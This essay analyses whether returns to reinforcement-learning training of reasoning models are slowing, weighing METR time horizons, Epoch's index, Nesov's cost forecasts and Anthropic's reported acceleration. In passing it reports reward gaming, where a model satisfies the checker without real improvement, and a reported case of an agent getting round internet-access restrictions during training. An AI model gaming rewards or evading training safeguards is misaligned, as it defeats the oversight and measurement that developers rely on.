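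Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that training made the model more reliable without narrowing its range of solutions. This is weak evidence because pass@16 was measured on training problems, and 16 attempts may be too few to reveal narrowing. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with RL-trained models. Measuring returns by training steps instead of compute can also make them look better if later steps involve longer traces.

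Meta, however, penalised long thinking when training Muse Spark. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its traces again. This supports the reply to Ord that training can reduce the cost of use, though Meta's account gives no figure for the saving.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted straight lines and S-curves to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen training runs, and both shapes fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

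Doubling the compute was thus enough to separate the two curves in one run, but the two runs had opposite results. The run with more varied training levelled off sooner, which is some evidence against the idea that variety sustains progress. However, the 5,000 programming problems added little variety, and a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer an explanation for such curves. In their mathematical model, training only changes how often a language model chooses each of its existing strategies, and the language model solves a problem if it chooses a valid strategy and carries it out correctly. They prove that both the straight line and the S-curve approximate the resulting improvement over a limited range. Accuracy can therefore rise smoothly through elicitation alone, so a scaling curve by itself cannot show that a language model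 is learning new ways of reasoning.

Their analysis of real traces gives more mixed results. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 before the mathematics training to 2.66 after it. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model may use some of these approaches, but only rarely.

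Better pretraining can raise the returns too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models that differ in how well they predict text. Models that predicted text better scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the relationship became more regular as that amount grew. This supports the broader version of scaling, in which reinforcement learning and pretraining grow together. A slope measured on one base model may therefore not hold for the next.

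### Whether better environments would speed things up

Some defenders of scaling say returns have been disappointing because developers used the added computation on poor training environments, and that progress will jump once they have good ones. Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), written for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. He thinks improving environments already contributed to progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend includes their effect and further improvements are needed just to keep it going.

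A slope like Ord's may therefore overstate what computation alone adds. Suppose about half of the 15 points per tenfold increase in training computation came from better environments introduced at the same time. Computation alone would then add only 7.5 points, and a developer who stopped improving the environments would need a hundredfold increase to gain the same 15. OpenAI's charts do not separate the two contributions.

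Greenblatt also estimates how much companies could afford to spend. He guesses that OpenAI would spend about 30 billion dollars in 2025 and Anthropic about 6 billion, and thinks that a twentieth of such budgets would be a reasonable amount for environments. A billion dollars would buy:

- 10 million environments at 100 dollars each, about an hour of a software engineer's time;
- 1 million environments at 1,000 dollars each;
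- 100,000 environments at 10,000 dollars each.

He estimates that the computation for training on one hard programming task costs 10 to 1,000 dollars, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. Mechanize's estimate is higher, which supports his point that developers can justify spending a lot on each environment.

Turning that much money into good environments would take time, which is one reason Greenblatt expects steady progress instead of a jump. Models might speed this up by building environments themselves, but he expects their help to increase gradually, and guessed in 2025 that they were about three years from doing most of the work alone.

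He calls the existing trend fast, and calculates that if it continues, models will within three years be able to complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. He also allows for breakthroughs large enough to break the trend, and counts perhaps two in the past 20 years. But if steady progress depends on continual hard-won improvements, it is poor evidence for Amodei's premise that clever methods matter little. The trend could reflect growth in computation or in the number of researchers finding new ideas, and the two have increased together.

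### What another hundredfold would bring

Sutskever doubts that scaling much further would be enough. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies liked pretraining because more data and computation reliably gave better models. He expects a return to research, now with very large computers. He told Patel that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he does not believe it would transform everything.

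His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. He suspects developers also design environments with well-known tests in mind, which would explain why models do better on the tests than in ordinary work.

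The analogy leaves out what the second student already knew, which weakens it. Amodei could answer that a model acquires that background through pretraining and broad reinforcement learning. The curves in this section cannot settle the disagreement, because they show how a model's accuracy rises as it trains on a set of tasks, not how quickly it learns a new one.

Sutskever gives no calculation for the hundredfold claim, but Ord's rule allows a rough one. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning alone would add about 30 points on a test like AIME. It would also be only two of the six tenfold increases that Ord thinks a GPT generation would require. If pretraining increased a hundredfold as well, that would be comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Sutskever's view therefore implies either that the next such step will improve models less than that one did, or that an equal improvement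 would still leave them learning too poorly from experience.

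## What slowing returns would indicate

If the next hundredfold increase in training improves models less than the last one did, the reason might be that rewarding right answers is too crude a way to teach reasoning. Critics will probably take the slowdown as proof of this, but progress can also slow because developers run short of money or good tasks, or choose to pause training. Sometimes models keep improving but the tests don't detect it.

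### Three kinds of slowdown

Progress per year depends on how much each increase in compute improves a model and on how fast developers increase compute:

$$\text{points per year}=\text{points per tenfold increase}\times\text{tenfold increases per year}$$

At Ord's 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a developer who multiplies compute by 3.55 each year gains about 8 points a year. If the developer can only afford to multiply it by 1.4, the gain drops to about 2 points a year, even though each tenfold increase still brings 15. This sharp slowdown would appear in a chart of scores by date but not in a chart of scores by compute. Conversely, if returns fell to 8 points per tenfold increase while developers began to multiply compute by ten each year, scores would still rise by about 8 points a year.

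A score can also flatten because it is close to its maximum. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics tests with a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, a model with an ability of 0 gets such questions right 50% of the time. Raising its ability one unit at a time takes the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The steps in ability are equal, but the first adds 23 points to the score and the last adds 3. Estimating ability with this formula corrects for the flattening as long as some questions remain hard. Once a model answers everything correctly, the test gives only a lower limit on its ability.

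### Six explanations to rule out

A slowdown has at least six possible causes that do not require the method to be too crude, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What has happened | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the base model | Training has already brought out most of what the base model can do | A better base model restores the gains, with the same environments and the same amount of reinforcement learning |
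| Shortage of good environments | The model has learned what its tasks can teach | New environments restore the gains, with the same base model |
| Slower growth of compute | Developers add less compute each year | Gains per year fall, but gains per tenfold increase hold steady |
| Exhausted or flawed tests | Models have reached the highest score the test allows | Harder or corrected tests still show gains |
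| Gaming of rewards | The model has learned to satisfy the checker | Scores keep rising, but work that experts check does not improve |
| Deliberate pauses | Developers have stopped training or held back models | Progress resumes when training does, or unreleased models turn out to have kept improving |

The first two causes are hard to tell apart because developers usually change the base model and the environments together. Four training runs would separate them, one for each pairing of the old or new base model with the old or new environments. If the old base model gained 2 points with either set of environments and the new one gained 10, the old base model was limiting the gains.

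Gaming is the exception because the scores don't slow down. This happened with Motwani and colleagues' story-writing model under a fixed rubric. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the slowdown in actual improvement.

Several developers paused some training in 2026, mainly for security reasons. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of that month that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later relayed a report that the company had shelved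 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release keeps a model out of public comparisons without undoing its training, so a chart of public models can flatten while developers continue to make progress.

A slowdown supports the claim that the method is too crude only if it continues after the remedies have been tried. Even then, defenders could always ask for another remedy, such as a larger base model or more varied tasks. For the test to be fair, they would have to say beforehand how large an improvement in each input should be enough to restore the gains. If a better base model does restore them, that supports the critics' premise that training mostly elicits existing abilities, but it counts against their conclusion, because Amodei's version of scaling includes better base models.

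### How much a slowdown should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem shows how far a slowdown should move an undecided observer. All the numbers in this example are invented. The observer starts with even odds that the critics are right. She thinks a slowdown is 80% likely if they are right and 40% likely if they are wrong, since any of the six other causes could produce one. After seeing a slowdown, she should put the chance that the critics are right at

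$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}=0.67.$$

A slowdown is twice as likely if the critics are right as if they are wrong, so observing one only doubles the odds that they are right.

Each remedy that fails to end the slowdown strengthens the evidence, because it makes an ordinary cause less likely. The table assumes that no remedy would work if the critics were right, so the 80% stays fixed.

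| Chance of a lasting slowdown if the critics are wrong | Chance that the critics are right |
|---|---|
| 40% (no remedies tried) | 67% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 5% | 94% |

Continued progress is evidence for the defenders, but not proof. With the same invented numbers, the chance of no slowdown is 20% if the critics are right and 60% if they are wrong, so seeing none would lower the observer's confidence in the critics from 50% to 25%. Continued progress would count much less against critics who expect the slowdown to come later. If they gave another year without a slowdown a 50% chance and the defenders gave it 60%, such a year would lower the observer's confidence in them only from 50% to about 45%.

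Progress on tests could also continue without leading to AGI, if models remained unable to learn a new job by doing it.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the best-known forecast of a slowdown, is about money and data more than the training method. Nesov argues that training compute has grown so fast because companies have spent much more on each new system, which they cannot keep doing for long unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

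| Year | Cost of a leading training system | Arithmetic operations in a pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | not estimated | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 4–5 billion dollars | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 22–28 billion dollars | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 140 billion dollars | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The figures for 2026 and 2028 are projections. Nesov estimates that the computing power of a leading system grows by a factor of 3.55 a year, partly because its cost grows by a factor of 2.35 a year. He considers a cost of 140 billion dollars in 2028 borderline plausible. At the same pace, a system in 2030 would cost 770 billion dollars, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has passed important thresholds of ability by then. Once spending stops growing, computing power can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper for the same performance, which is by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Computing power would have grown about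 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov also expects text to run out. Many leading models are now sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Sparse models need less compute to reach a given level of performance but more text to use that compute best. A very sparse model trained on a 2026 system might ideally use 400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets disclosed by spring 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, which would provide up to 200 trillion tokens. A 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times, which Nesov thinks would probably not work well.

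His third assumption concerns reasoning-trace training. In spring 2025 he saw no public evidence that it kept improving models beyond a modest amount of training, or that it generalised far beyond competition mathematics and programming. He cited the coverage comparisons by Yue and colleagues, and another experiment in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 reasoning traces made models about as good as those trained by reinforcement learning. If reasoning-trace training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model limits what it can achieve, and base models would improve more slowly after 2028. He allowed that such training might create new abilities with more compute, and expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

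Readers challenged the size and timing of the slowdown. One expected chip production to keep growing, so that compute would grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year after the boom and slow by a factor of 2.8 instead of Nesov's 3.7. Another pointed out that developers take time to learn how to use larger systems, and that research continues to produce gains on existing computers for a while. If growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, this reader did not expect an obvious slowdown in progress until 2031 or 2032.

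If Nesov is right about money, progress per year will fall even if reinforcement learning works as well as ever. That slowdown would be weak evidence that the method is too crude. The critics would need to show that gains per tenfold increase in compute had also fallen, and that a shortage of pretraining text was not the reason.

### Whether reasoning training was a one-time gain

On a related view, progress will slow sooner, once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining and, as Ord's ratios show, multiplying that compute further becomes expensive. Reasoning-trace training would then have given models a one-time gain, with progress continuing from there at roughly the rate that preceded it.

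The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, turns this into a testable forecast about METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, but in models from 2024 and 2025 it was doubling about every three and a half months. The essay's best guess is that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute.

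Two years at the faster pace means almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the slower pace. Models' time horizons would be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which amounts to two extra years of progress at the slower pace. A return to seven-month doublings would mean that this gain was a one-off, though models would keep it. Reinforcement learning would still be useful, since developers would apply it to each better base model.

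### Epoch's index

Epoch's Capabilities Index puts results from many tests on a single scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

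The scores show no sign of returning to the earlier rate of growth. Extending the older trend line to September 2026 gives a score of about 145, while the newer line has reached 165, a difference of about three years of progress at the older rate. If a one-time gain caused this difference, it must have arrived over two years, which is possible if developers were still raising the share of compute used for reinforcement learning.

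At the end of August, though, the same data could have looked like a slowdown. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 from its release on 9 June, and the trend line had risen to about 2.5 points above that score. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, and Epoch's page lists its score as 167, slightly above the trend.

The index can also take months to reveal a real slowdown. Epoch calculates a range that should contain the next leading model's score 90% of the time, which in September was about 162 to 171. If the rate of progress had halved on 9 June and the best score had then followed the slower line exactly, it would have stayed within the range until about mid-December. A two-week training pause would lower the score by only about half a point, so the index can't show whether the pauses of 2026 made any difference.

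The index is also a poor guide to causes. In April, Epoch found signs of acceleration in the index, METR's time horizons and its own collection of mathematics tests. These measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Epoch found no acceleration in a fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could have missed a change.

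Epoch also warns that developers started using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning at about the same time, so the acceleration can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. A future slowdown in the index would be just as hard to attribute to any one of them.

### Why METR's time horizons became hard to read

METR's time horizons show how a test can run short of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models precisely. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models using a revised set of tasks, and the new estimates mostly agreed with the old ones within their margins of error. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to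 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set. By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. So a real slowdown would have looked much the same as an acceleration on its chart.

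Measuring time horizons at a higher success rate leaves more room to see improvement on the same tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and notes that horizons at 80% are much shorter. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% chart showed rapid improvement up to o3 and then a return to the earlier slope, as the one-time-gain view predicts. Others, including some METR staff, suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. Marcus also argues that much of the recent advance probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. If so, a rising time horizon is weak evidence that reasoning-trace training itself is still producing gains.

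METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, doubling had not yet slowed back to every seven months by the time of the update. They also suggest that the earlier uncertainty arose because the tests had become too easy, since a harder set showed further gains.

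Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the critics' fourth premise, that gains stay near checkable tasks. But they are first measurements, so they cannot show whether models are improving more slowly at judgement than at programming.

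### Research tasks inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks are misleading because they need tasks that a program can mark. He relies instead on data OpenAI and Google have published about the research tasks their staff give to models. By his calculation, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark scores predict the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

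Part of the gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but thinks the gap is too large for it to explain fully. He also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends or the *AI 2027* forecast implied.

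Naam had read an earlier release of OpenAI's data, in September, as showing no improvement on real research tasks. The company's November figures make that reading hard to sustain for longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these success rates for agents working without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
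|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete about a quarter to a third of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's much shorter 80% horizon, because an agent may fail one short task in five for reasons that better reasoning would not necessarily fix, such as unclear instructions or broken tools.

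OpenAI's data help test whether models have merely learned to game their rewards. If they had, benchmark scores would rise while success on real research tasks stayed flat. Success on real tasks has risen, but OpenAI measured it itself, and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. OpenAI also found that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Success also varies greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software for running models.

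### Faster progress can hide falling returns

Some evidence points to acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

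METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to another year of progress. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

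Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that this reading can't be sustained given the unreleased models.

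Naam offers two other explanations. Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Their finding does not necessarily contradict METR, since a company can hire more researchers and run more experiments without its training runs growing any faster.

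Even if METR is right, the acceleration doesn't show that returns to reasoning-trace training are holding steady. Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points a year, 7 from larger training runs and 7 from new research ideas. If AI assistance doubles the contribution of research to 14 points while the returns to training fall by half to 3.5, the total still rises to 17.5 points a year.

The base model's limit and a shortage of good environments are the hardest explanations to separate. The best available clue comes from tests without a reasoning trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, estimates that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median forecast had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The ability to work without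 a trace, which a trace builds on, has therefore improved quickly, so stagnant base models are less likely to be holding back progress.

This evidence is indirect, because reinforcement learning may also have improved what GPT-6 Astra can do without a reasoning trace, and the model scored close to the maximum on the tests. A direct answer would require doing the four training runs described earlier on a flagship model. Only a leading developer could afford them, and it would have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.
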